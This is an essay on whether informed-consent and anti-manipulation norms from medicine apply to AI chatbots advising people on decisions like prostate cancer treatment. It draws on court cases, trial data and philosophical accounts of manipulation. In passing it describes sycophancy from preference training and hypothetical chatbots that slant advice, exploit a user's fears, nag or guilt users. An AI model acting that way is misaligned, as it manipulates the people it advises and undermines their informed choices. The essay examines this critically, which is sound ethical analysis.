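# Informed consent and non-manipulation as norms for AI systems that advise people on high-stakes decisions

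## What informed consent requires and what an AI adviser is

A person gives informed consent when they are able to make the decision, have learned and understood what matters to it, and agree voluntarily. Doctors normally need this consent before they operate on a patient or enrol one in a trial. The requirement is fairly recent. The Hippocratic writings of ancient Greece told physicians to conceal most things from the patient, and the view that the doctor knows best lasted well into the twentieth century. Courts and ethicists then replaced it with a rule that leaves the decision to the patient, mostly on the grounds that this protects patients and respects their autonomy. A related norm forbids manipulation, which is roughly wrongful influence that doesn't involve force or threats, so a doctor may recommend an operation but may not trick the patient into it.

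People now consult AI chatbots about equally serious decisions, such as whether to have surgery, where to put their savings, how to answer a lawsuit, or whether to leave a marriage. An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that a person (the user) consults about a decision that is theirs to make and live with. The user signs no consent form, and often no professional takes part. It is an open question whether norms developed for doctors can govern such a conversation, so we begin with what those norms require of doctors.

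### The elements of consent

*Informed consent and the family physician* (1981), an article for practising doctors, lists four elements of consent: the patient is competent, the consent is voluntary, the information is sufficient, and the patient understands it. Consent can fail at any of these, or at a fifth element, authorisation, which is the act of saying yes.

- **Capacity** is the ability to understand a decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. An unconscious patient lacks it, and so may someone with advanced dementia. An earlier written instruction or a proxy then has to stand in.
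- **Disclosure** means telling the person the relevant facts, including the adviser's own interests. Lies and omissions defeat it. So does a true statement in words the patient cannot follow, such as a grim prognosis in obscure Latin, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.
- **Understanding** can fail after perfect disclosure. Many people who join placebo-controlled trials do not grasp that they may receive the placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and not to treat them, even when researchers have explained it in plain language.
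- **Voluntariness** is freedom from controlling influence by others. A threat removes it, and an unspoken threat can be enough: a doctor invites her own patient into her own study, and he has good reason to fear worse care if he declines.
- **Authorisation** may be a signature, or just holding still when the nurse approaches with a syringe. It fails when the person understood everything and agreed to nothing, or agreed to a different procedure.

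Philosophers disagree about how much understanding valid consent needs. On one view, a person who has not understood has not authorised anything, however good the explanation was. On the other, consent is valid as long as the doctor or researcher gave the person a fair and clear opportunity to understand, even if the person ignored it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for each view. If only understanding counted, a researcher could leave some serious risks off a consent form because a full list would make it too long to follow, which seems wrong. If only opportunity counted, it would be hard to say why a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should explain it again. The dispute matters for a chatbot because it can show a user every relevant fact and, unless it asks, get no sign that the user understood any of them.

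### From medical custom to what the patient needs to know

Courts long measured disclosure by what doctors customarily said. Three cases mark the change.

In January 1954, doctors at Stanford's hospital anaesthetised Martin Salgo, a 55-year-old man with cramping pains in his legs, and injected a contrast dye into his aorta to find a blockage on X-ray. He woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. His surgeon had told him that his condition was serious but had not explained all the possible outcomes of the procedure. A jury awarded him $250,000, which the trial judge cut to $213,355. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), the appeal court reversed the judgment because the judge had wrongly told the jury to infer negligence from the events themselves. The opinion is still important because, according to *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy*, it introduced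 the term "informed consent" into law. On the traditional account, described in LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, it was also the first time a court appeared to accept that a doctor could be liable for withholding important facts beyond the nature of the procedure.

Fifteen years later a federal appeal court in Washington considered who decides which facts are important. Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk at the FBI, had severe pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, proposed a laminectomy, the removal of the rear arch of a vertebra. Spence did not mention that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother telephoned to ask whether the operation was serious, Spence answered that it was no more serious than any other. She signed the consent form after the operation. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within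 hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad practice because it might frighten them away from surgery they needed.

In *Canterbury v. Spence*, Judge Robinson (1972) rejected the test most American courts then used, which asked whether doctors in the area customarily gave such a warning. He doubted that any such custom existed, and feared that courts would mistake a habit of silence for one. He also thought patients differ too much for a general practice to settle what each should hear. Above all, he argued that the decision to disclose is often not a medical judgement. Doctors learn from their training that a laminectomy paralyses one patient in a hundred, but not whether this young man would accept that risk to be rid of his pain. The court therefore required doctors to disclose material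 risks. As quoted in *Professional Practice Standard of Disclosure*, a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding about the treatment.

British courts deferred to medical custom for longer. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting her first child in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and the risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth was 9 to 10%. When the shoulders do stick, the chance that a trapped cord starves the baby of oxygen is below 0.1%. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk of the shoulders sticking because she thought most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders stuck for twelve minutes, and he was born with cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's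 claim because expert witnesses had found the obstetrician's silence acceptable and because Montgomery, though she had voiced worry about the baby's size more than once, had not asked about specific risks.

The UK Supreme Court disagreed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, where Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. They added that materiality cannot be reduced to a percentage, because the importance of a risk also depends on what the patient hopes to gain and what the alternatives are. The doctor must hold a conversation that leaves the patient able to decide, and does not fulfil that duty by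 "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature.

The judges allowed exceptions for emergencies, for patients who make clear that they would rather not know, and for information that would seriously damage the patient's health. A doctor may not use the health exception to keep a patient from making a choice the doctor thinks unwise. The obstetrician's reason for saying nothing was very similar.

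These cases leave three standards of disclosure, which can give different answers about the same fact. *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case that Kerr and Reed drew on, illustrates this. A patient already blind in one eye faced a procedure that might blind the other. Under the professional standard, the surgeon may leave the risk unmentioned if responsible colleagues would. Under the reasonable-person standard, the surgeon must tell her what an ordinary patient in her position would want to hear. Under the particular-patient standard, her anxious questions about risks also matter, as would any concern of hers that most people don't share. This standard best protects unusual values, but it is the hardest to meet because the doctor has to find out what those values are. The Supreme Court's test reduces this difficulty by holding doctors responsible only for what they know or ought to know.

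Critics objected that some patients prefer to trust their doctor, and Kerr and Reed replied that those patients may decline the information. Critics also objected that a consultation is too short to cover every risk. The judges replied that professional guidance had long asked for much the same conversation, and that a legal duty makes hurried doctors pause to have it. They conceded that lawsuits might become harder to predict, but thought the benefits justified this.

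### What an AI adviser is

The complaint about time applies less to a chatbot, which can answer follow-up questions at any hour and for as long as the user wants. Knowing the particular patient is harder, because a chatbot usually has only what the user has typed in this conversation or earlier ones, although some developers give it access to more information. *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* describes a chatbot that draws on the patient's electronic health record, built because clinicians have too little time for this kind of dialogue.

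The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a vast amount of writing. Then they show human raters pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Modern training also uses ratings by other AI models and tasks with checkable answers. Human raters judge an answer when they read it and never learn how the operation turned out five years later. When raters like agreement and reassurance, training on their choices can produce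 sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Patients' own ratings have a similar limit. *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, a review, summarises a 2025 study by Trapp in which clinicians and patients judged chatbot answers about radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Of the patients, 94% found the answers easy to understand and 89% believed them accurate. These ratings suggest that the answers were readable, but they do not establish the understanding that consent requires, because a person can find a text easy, believe it and still get the risks wrong.

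Informed consent as a norm for AI advisers applies to conversations between an AI and the person it advises, such as a man who types his diagnosis into a chatbot at home. He knows that he is talking to a machine. He needs an accurate account of his options that he can follow and that does not push him toward a choice. Doctors' use of AI raises a separate question. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Code a Decision-Making Aid* builds on earlier work that tried out ChatGPT in the meetings where British specialists discuss each prostate cancer patient. In those meetings the doctor is still the adviser, and the question is whether the team must tell the patient that it consulted a machine.

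### A man with localised prostate cancer

Suppose a man of about 60 has a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that often rises with prostate cancer. The result leads to a biopsy, which finds a tumour that has not spread beyond the prostate. His doctors offer surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy, or monitoring, which means regular tests and treatment only if the cancer seems to advance. He asks a chatbot to help him choose.

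There is good evidence to inform this choice. In the British ProtecT trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men aged 50 to 69 to one of the three options. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported deaths and the course of the cancer after a median of 15 years, with complete follow-up for 98% of the men. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) reports the side effects men described in yearly questionnaires, and MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions* gives the figures at six months.

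| Out of every 100 men in each group | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (15 years) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Died of any cause (15 years) | 23 | 21 | 21 |
| Cancer spread to lymph nodes or other organs (15 years) | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Started long-term hormone treatment (15 years) | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Wore pads for leaking urine, at 6 months | 4 | 46 | 5 |
| Wore pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11 | 18–24 | 3–8 |
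| Had erections firm enough for intercourse, at 6 months | 52 | 12 | 22 |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse, at 7 years | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Leaked stool at least weekly, at 12 years | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Before treatment, 67 men in 100 had erections firm enough for intercourse. By year 12 that number had fallen to between 13 and 17 in all three groups, so the groups in the table differ largely in how soon the loss comes.

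Only 45 men died of prostate cancer, and chance could easily explain the difference in deaths between the groups. That does not prove the options equal, because the data are consistent with anything from surgery cutting the death rate by about two thirds, compared with monitoring, to surgery raising it by nearly two fifths. The evidence on spread is stronger, and surgery and radiotherapy each roughly halved the share of men whose cancer spread, preventing it in four or five men in 100.

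The monitoring column also combines men who stayed on monitoring with men who later had treatment, because Hamdy and colleagues counted every man in the group he was first assigned to, and 61 of every 100 men who began with monitoring eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. Donovan and colleagues separated the two groups in an exploratory analysis and found that 3% of the men who stayed on monitoring wore pads, compared with 16% of those who went on to treatment. The answer to "What happens if I choose monitoring?" therefore depends on whether it covers everyone who starts monitoring or only those who stay on it, and a man cannot know in advance whether he will stay on it.

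Care has also changed since the trial recruited its patients, when doctors did not yet routinely use MRI scans to find and follow these tumours. The trial's monitoring relied mainly on PSA tests. In an editorial reported by Cancer World, the oncologist Oliver Sartor wrote that nobody should monitor patients this way today and that current methods would probably reduce the spread seen in the monitoring group. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a later review, also warns against applying the estimates directly to men with confirmed low-risk cancer under modern surveillance. The figures for side effects are less dated, since studies of newer techniques, including robot-assisted surgery, found much the same pattern over their first few years.

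The man's age further complicates the advice. Among men under 65, prostate cancer killed 1.5% of those assigned to monitoring, 1.7% of those assigned to surgery and 2.9% of those assigned to radiotherapy. Among older men, the death rate from prostate cancer was highest in the monitoring group. A 60-year-old would surely want to know this, but there tends to be less evidence the more specific the advice is to the patient. The comparison for younger men rests on 21 deaths, and Hamdy and colleagues urge caution about it.

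Because the numbers of deaths are so close, the decision is preference-sensitive, meaning the best answer depends on what the man values as well as on the facts. He may or may not accept a high chance of leaking urine to lower the chance that the cancer spreads. For this reason, Donovan and colleagues set no threshold for how large a side effect must be to count, and left that judgment to patients and clinicians. They observe that the same leakage bothers men very differently, depending on their age, work and social life.

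## Whether consent rules made for treatment apply to advice

When the man with prostate cancer agrees to surgery, he permits a particular person to do a particular thing to his body. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general form, A consents to B's doing something to A, under some description of what B will do. Without his permission, the surgery would be battery. A chatbot that advises the man never touches him, so it isn't obvious that it needs his consent to anything.

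### What the user might be consenting to

He might be consenting to take advice from a machine, to let that advice influence him, or to the treatment he ends up choosing.

Consent covers an act only as the person giving it understands that act. Someone who opens an AI app and types a question has agreed to receive advice. But if he believes the source is independent when the company behind it earns money from a chain of surgical clinics, he has agreed to something other than what he is getting.

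Consent to influence is harder to define than consent to treatment, because nobody can list in advance the sentences that will sway the person being advised. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty discusses a similar case, in which Taylor asks permission to surprise Cameron and Cameron agrees. If the surprise turns out to be a punch, Cameron can reasonably complain that this was not the sort of thing he had in mind. Dougherty leans towards the view that Cameron consented only to the range of acts he implicitly understood. A request for advice seems to work the same way. A man who asks for advice about surgery agrees to hear evidence, arguments and probably a frank recommendation, but not to be told about incontinence in every answer because a company wants fewer men to choose surgery.

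The patient will give his consent for the treatment to a surgeon, but the chatbot may leave him with beliefs that undermine that consent. Dougherty holds that a doctor cannot rely on a patient's consent if she knows he gave it because he was in too poor a position to choose, even if she did nothing to put him there. A surgeon who learns that her patient thinks monitoring means no further tests must therefore correct him before she accepts his signature. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage has no such check, because that decision gives nobody permission to do anything and so does not involve consent in the strict sense.

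### Why consent matters, and which reasons reach advice

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists seven reasons that philosophers have given for requiring consent, and some depend on the body more than others.

Two justifications for requiring consent to medical treatment, self-ownership and personal integrity, apply poorly to advice. On the self-ownership view, people own their bodies roughly as they own land, so a doctor who treats them without permission trespasses, but an adviser does not. Even within medicine, this view has trouble explaining why doctors must inform patients, since property rights seldom require a visitor to teach the owner anything, and informing is most of what an adviser does. On personal integrity, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin remarked that he could move out of a badly designed house but not out of his body. Since people can't move out of their minds either, one could try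 to extend integrity to beliefs and values, but then a friend's good argument would also need permission.

Protecting patients, as a reason for requiring consent, applies more easily to advice. Patients usually know what is good for them better than doctors do, and bad advice can harm them, as bad surgery can. But protection can also justify steering them. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical case in which algorithms reliably predict which treatments patients would be glad to have had, although they refuse them now. If a chatbot could predict that this man would be happier after surgery, a rule that existed only to protect him would favour pushing him towards it.

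Autonomy, in the sense of living by a plan one has chosen, fits advice better than treatment. A surgeon who tries an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient without his consent grossly violates the consent requirement, but it is awkward to call this an interference with the patient's choices, since he was not deciding or doing anything at the time. An adviser, however, affects people only through their choices. Still, respect for autonomy does not always favour telling people more. Velleman argued that removing the option of voluntary euthanasia can free patients from family pressure to take it, and a developer could reason the same way about any option it would rather leave out.

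Consent also guards against abuse such as deceit, coercion and exploitation, all of which an adviser can commit with words. But preventing abuse justifies only minimal requirements, because it cannot explain why a doctor who has abused nobody must still correct a patient's misunderstanding.

Other philosophers justify consent rules by the need to preserve trust, because people who expect honesty keep consulting doctors and joining trials. But a violation that nobody can discover does not damage trust. A user sees only his own conversations and cannot tell whether the chatbot slants its answers to everyone, so this argument is weakest where the slant is best hidden. Some versions of the argument are based instead on the trust a patient has already placed in a doctor, which assumes a relationship that a user and a chatbot may not have.

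The last reason, non-domination, is common in political philosophy and rare in bioethics. It holds that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control, and consent gives patients a veto over people who know far more than they do. Critics answer that close supervision could prevent arbitrary control without consent, but supervised doctors must still ask for it. Likewise, audits might stop a company from slanting its chatbot's advice, but they would not entitle the chatbot to decide for the user.

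The case for requiring a formal act of permission is therefore weak for advice, while the case for honesty, relevant information and freedom from control is about as strong as it is in medicine. Medical consent likewise consists of several requirements that vary in strictness. A nurse drawing blood need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle, but she may not hold down a patient who refuses or exploit his ignorance. The requirements tighten when the intervention is risky, life-changing or intimate, when it involves disputed values, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests or no supervisor. A private conversation about prostate surgery meets several of these conditions.

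Scale complicates the comparison. Many people accept smoke-free bar laws even though these add to the stigma of smoking and are meant partly to make smokers quit. Most would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell for the same purpose. Like the law, a chatbot reaches a whole population under one set of instructions. But each user consults it alone about his own problem, as he would a doctor, and that is a good reason to hold it to the doctor's standard.

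### Permission, disclosure and understanding

Beauchamp and Faden (1995) distinguish two meanings of "informed consent" in *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*. In the demanding sense, a person intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without being substantially controlled by others. In the institutional sense, consent is any approval the rules count as effective, such as a signature on the right form. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old can authorise an operation in the demanding sense without giving legally effective consent, and an adult can sign a form without reading it. Doctors have often overlooked the role of authorisation. When a 1982 survey asked American physicians what informed consent meant, only 26% mentioned the patient's permission or agreement.

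A user who clicks "I agree" on a chatbot's terms of service consents in the institutional sense, but the click is poor evidence that he understood anything. The demanding sense of consent does not fully apply to advice, because the user isn't authorising the chatbot to do anything to him. But its conditions of understanding and freedom from control make sense for any serious decision.

Philosophers disagree about how these conditions fit together. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, argue that researchers must disclose facts mainly to avoid controlling the volunteer's decision. Suppose an experimental drug has four risks. One researcher knows of two and discloses both. A second knows of three, discloses the same two and withholds the third. Their volunteers understand the same facts, but only the second volunteer's consent seems invalid.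 The volunteers' understanding cannot explain this difference, which Bromwich and Millum attribute to the second researcher deciding what the volunteer would get to consider.

They call it fraudulent disclosure when someone asking for consent withholds or misrepresents information that they know and have reason to think would sway the person deciding. Kind motives do not excuse it. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients without mentioning cancer, because they thought the word would cause needless fear. The term also covers explanations that ignore misunderstandings known from research to be common. A developer fails in the same way if it has data showing that users mistake monitoring for no care at all and changes nothing.

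Strictly, the definition covers only people who ask for permission, which advisers don't do, but its underlying point about control still applies. A researcher who should have known about a risk but didn't has wronged the volunteer through incompetence, but has not taken control of his decision. Similarly, a chatbot that invents a survival figure is incompetent, while one whose developer has told it not to mention incontinence is being used to control the user's decision.

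Bromwich and Millum therefore side with those who require a fair opportunity to understand rather than full understanding. Dougherty agrees, but argues that some understanding is necessary. In his example, a refugee is trapped under rubble. A medic can pull her out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could free her safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses and kills her first. The medic and the refugee share no language, so he mimes pulling her out, and she gives a thumbs-up. He has explained all he can, but her gesture does not make the rescue consensual, because she doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the option of waiting. He must instead act on his best judgement of her interests.

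On this view, a person must understand the major risks and benefits and know that alternatives exist. The man with prostate cancer must understand that he has three options and roughly how they compare on death, spread and side effects. His choice could still be valid if he missed the rates of hormone treatment. Dougherty gives a similar example of failed disclosure, in which a man agrees to have his prostate removed because his physician has not told him that it will make him sterile. Dougherty adds that how much effort someone must put into explaining depends on the signs of confusion. For a minor study, an information sheet may be enough until the reader says he doesn't understand.

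### Recommendations and the four models

None of this requires an adviser to be neutral. Beauchamp and Faden reproduce seven elements of consent from the standard textbook by Beauchamp and Childress, and one of them is the recommendation of a plan. Doctors disagree about how far a recommendation should draw on the patient's values or challenge them. Emanuel and Emanuel describe four answers in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992). A chatbot advising the man with prostate cancer would give quite different replies depending on which one it followed.

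- **Paternalistic.** The doctor assumes that everyone shares the same idea of what is best, and selects information that favours it. The chatbot would tell the man that surgery halves the risk of spread and that he should book it. It would say little about pads.
- **Informative.** The doctor assumes that the patient knows his values and lacks only facts. The chatbot would give him the trial's figures with their uncertainties, offer to explain them, and recommend nothing.
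- **Interpretive.** The doctor assumes that the patient's values are unclear or in conflict, and helps him work them out. The chatbot would ask what he would find hardest to live with. If he dreads leakage more than he fears spread, it would suggest that monitoring fits him best, and ask whether it has understood him.
- **Deliberative.** The doctor also argues about which health-related values deserve more weight. The chatbot might say that he is letting the word "cancer" outweigh years of ordinary life, recommend monitoring for that reason, and leave him free to disagree.

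Emanuel and Emanuel think each model has its place. Paternalism suits emergencies, and the informative model may suit a walk-in clinic where doctor and patient will not meet again. As a general ideal they prefer the deliberative model, chiefly because of how they understand autonomy. In their view, people are often unsure what they want, and someone who has considered whether his wants are worth having governs himself more than someone who chooses without examining them. Other people can help him examine them. Emanuel and Emanuel also point out that patients already choose doctors partly for their values and expect doctors to argue against smoking.

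They also list objections: doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, patients come for treatment and not for moral discussion, and persuasion can become paternalism. They reply that a good teacher persuades without imposing.

The deliberative model is harder to defend for a chatbot than for a doctor. A cardiologist who favours aggressive treatment influences only her own patients, and they can look for another cardiologist. A widely used chatbot may press the same values on everyone who asks, and users may not be able to tell what those values are. The interpretive reply looks like a safer default for a stranger with a preference-sensitive decision, because it bases the recommendation on what he says he cares about. But Emanuel and Emanuel warn that a hurried doctor may pass off her own values as the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may accept them.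 A chatbot has more time than a doctor, but the patient may be just as overwhelmed.

Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, had GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, imitate all four of Emanuel and Emanuel's models. They gave it a description of each model and Emanuel and Emanuel's own case, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer, and asked for a dialogue in each style. The dialogues differed recognisably in style, but also in the treatment they recommended. The paternalistic doctor pressed for a mastectomy, while the deliberative doctor proposed removing only the tumour, followed by radiotherapy. Emanuel and Emanuel had written that survival was the same with either treatment. A patient who chose a style of conversation might therefore also be choosing an operation without realising it.

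The imitation was also uneven. In the printed extracts, the deliberative doctor mostly asks the patient which values matter to her and hardly argues for any, although arguing for values defines the deliberative model. The dialogues show that GPT-4 can imitate the styles, but because it also wrote the patient's lines, they don't show whether real patients would decide better. Zohny and colleagues themselves worry that patients would pick the style that suits their existing habits. Someone with firm but false beliefs might choose the informative style and never have them challenged.

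### "Just tell me what to do"

Many users don't want to be given figures or asked about their values. Patients make the same request of doctors, and bioethicists treat it as a waiver: the person gives up the right to information or hands over the decision. Waiving informed consent looks like an exercise of autonomy, since consent is a right and not a duty, but people cannot waive every right. Nobody can validly agree to become a slave, or perhaps to join a clinical trial they may never leave, and bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket consent to whatever the doctor thinks best. Waivers are easiest to accept when the person can revoke them at any time by asking for the facts.

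Bromwich and Millum describe Gabriel, who has taken part in half a dozen trials. He skims two paragraphs of a consent form and tells Dr Chang that he trusts her judgement more than his own. They think she may accept his consent because she was able and willing to explain the study and told him that she was. Dougherty likewise allows people to choose ignorance once they have had a proper chance to learn, but he thinks they still need to know roughly how large the risks are and that there are alternatives.

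A chatbot can respect the man's request within that limit. It can give him the essential facts in a few sentences, offer the rest, and then make a recommendation. It must still ask about his values, because otherwise it could only recommend what suits an average patient. Even if he waives information, the chatbot may not lie to him. Gabriel's case also differs from a new user's because he has long known the people he trusts.

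### Handing the consent conversation to a chatbot

Some ethicists would give chatbots a formal role in medical consent. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) imagine a patient, Jane, who has discussed contraception with her doctor and wants her fallopian tubes tied. In the weeks before surgery, she asks a chatbot app about the procedure. Her doctor receives the transcript, confirms the information and her consent on the day of surgery, and remains responsible for both. The app replaces a conversation that hospitals often leave to a junior doctor.

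Much of the argument rests on how badly the current system works. In a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among surgical interns in Ireland, 73% had never been supervised while taking consent. Patients commonly sign the consent form on the morning of the operation. Allen, Earp and colleagues suggest that if chatbots prove better than the current system, doctors may even have a duty to prefer them.

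Some early results favour using chatbots to inform patients. In *Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures*, Decker, Trang and colleagues (2023) found a chatbot's written accounts of six operations more readable, complete and accurate than surgeons'. A review, *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, describes a randomised trial in which patients who questioned GPT-3.0 understood the risks of coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) better than patients who went through the usual consent process with a physician.

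Users may click through a chatbot's questions as they do terms of service, and a chatbot can state falsehoods fluently. Allen, Earp and colleagues propose attention checks and accuracy tests, and note that junior doctors also make mistakes, usually with no transcript of the conversation. They concede that a language model cannot recognise that it is out of its depth or answer for its errors in the way a junior doctor can. Critics replied that the proposal underestimates how much of the trust in these conversations is trust between people. Some courts would not allow delegation at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, for example, found a surgeon's consent process invalid because he had left part of the explaining to his assistant.

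In the sample conversation, Jane writes that she is unsure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her partner or a counsellor. It never asks whether her partner is pressuring her, which bears on whether her consent would be voluntary. Junior doctors often miss this too, because they usually ask only whether the patient is willing to go ahead.

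Jane had decided in principle before she opened the app, and a doctor would read what it told her, whereas the man with prostate cancer is still undecided and nobody will read his conversation. Allen, Earp and colleagues leave the discussion of options and values that comes before a decision to future research, so their case for delegation gives only limited support to his use of a chatbot.

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, go further and propose that chatbots help patients clarify their values, with a doctor's consultation before and after. They argue that people rarely make important decisions alone. A house buyer who consults websites, relatives and a lawyer is no less autonomous for it, and a chatbot could provide similar support, which they call scaffolding. It could help a patient turn a vague wish for "quality of life" into something precise enough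 to guide the choice, and answer questions he thinks too trivial for a doctor. But people partly form their preferences as they choose, and a chatbot may settle them too early. If it asks the man how much risk of spread he would accept to stay continent, it has already told him which things to weigh against each other.

Clinical practice also suggests how much a chatbot should explain about itself. A patient needs to know the main risks of an operation, not the history of the disease. By analogy, a user needs to know where the figures come from, how certain they are and who profits from the advice, but not how the model computes its next word. The analogy is weaker when the user asks why the chatbot recommends monitoring, because the answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the recommendation. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson reply that doctors' thinking is opaque too, and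 that auditors can at least check a chatbot systematically, for example to see whether it presents survival rates or death rates.

### What a change in choices can prove

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson argue that a difference between what people choose with and without a chatbot does not by itself prove wrongful steering, because a chatbot that helped people understand their options ought to change some of their choices. Suppose 40 of 100 men choose monitoring after an ordinary consultation, and 60 of 100 do so when they also use a chatbot. Perhaps 20 men had wanted surgery because they believed it would save their lives, and changed their minds on learning how close the death rates are. But the totals would be the same if the chatbot had swayed those men by describing incontinence vividly and mentioning the cancer's possible spread in passing. Equal totals would not rule out steering either,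 since the chatbot could push some men towards surgery and as many others away from it.

They propose examining the decision itself. They would check whether it matches the values the person expressed beforehand, whether it survives reconsideration, and whether he can later recall the main facts, explain the choice by his own priorities, and regard it as his own. Most of these measures can mislead. People may feel in charge of a decision that someone else arranged, and a firmly instilled false belief will survive reconsideration. A match with the person's values means little unless someone recorded them before the conversation, because a choice would also match values that the chatbot had reshaped. Yet if people form some of their values by deliberating, a choice that departs from their earlier answers may reflect a sincere change of mind. Factual recall is easier to interpret. A man who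 comes away believing that nobody checks the cancer during monitoring has misunderstood one of his options, whichever treatment he chose.

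## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence

A chatbot that changes a man's mind about surgery may have told him something he needed to know, or it may have manipulated him. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence without force or threats does not help a developer tell which happened, because the definition does not specify what makes influence wrongful. Philosophers have proposed several answers, usually by offering a definition and looking for counterexamples, but none has won general agreement. The counterexamples are still worth examining because most resemble something a chatbot could do.

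### The main accounts

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes the dominant view as holding that a manipulator bypasses or subverts the other person's capacity to reason. This fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a flashed message makes viewers buy a drink without thinking. But most manipulation needs its target to think. Gorin imagines a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to religious voters. The plan works only if they reason that he is like them and so deserves their vote. A looser definition could cover all non-rational influence, but it would also make manipulation of a graphic warning about texting while driving, or of dressing up for an interview. Neither definition suits an AI adviser. Users think about its answers, so under the strict definition it could hardly ever manipulate them. Under the loose one, a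 few kind words to a frightened patient would count as manipulation.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone decides, in a way the person does not notice and could not easily notice. Suppose a chatbot has learned from earlier conversations that a man is terrified of hospitals, and it brings up hospital infections whenever he mentions surgery. He sees a list of risks and does not notice that the chatbot is exploiting his fear.

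The usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is the guilt trip. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels, although she may know what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that such people are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing, and that a target who sees the strategy can take it into account. That may be true of many advertisements, but Janice could see through her father and still give in. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the moral worry that if exposure were enough to end manipulation, victims would be responsible for fighting it.

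The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. On his original account, manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider faulty, much as deceivers try to give people false beliefs. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello jealous while knowing he has no reason to be. An operator does something similar if it has its chatbot describe monitoring as "doing nothing" while knowing that monitoring involves regular tests.

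Nagging and peer pressure are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation is trickery, since they need not fool anyone. For AI advice, sincere fanatics are a bigger problem for this view. A developer who believes that every cancer should be surgically removed may design a chatbot's answers to cause dread. He thinks dread is the right response, so by his own standards he tricks nobody. Some philosophers therefore prefer an objective standard, but then someone has to decide how much fear is appropriate for a localised cancer.

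Another definition treats manipulation as pressure, such as nagging or peer pressure, that is too weak to count as coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King gave an early version in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In their example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he should take it, but he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. This definition leaves out Iago, who tricks Othello without pressuring him, and most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. A chatbot has less to threaten a patient with than his own doctor does, but it can nag him by bringing up surgery in every reply after he has said no. A companion chatbot can also tell him that his choice disappoints it.

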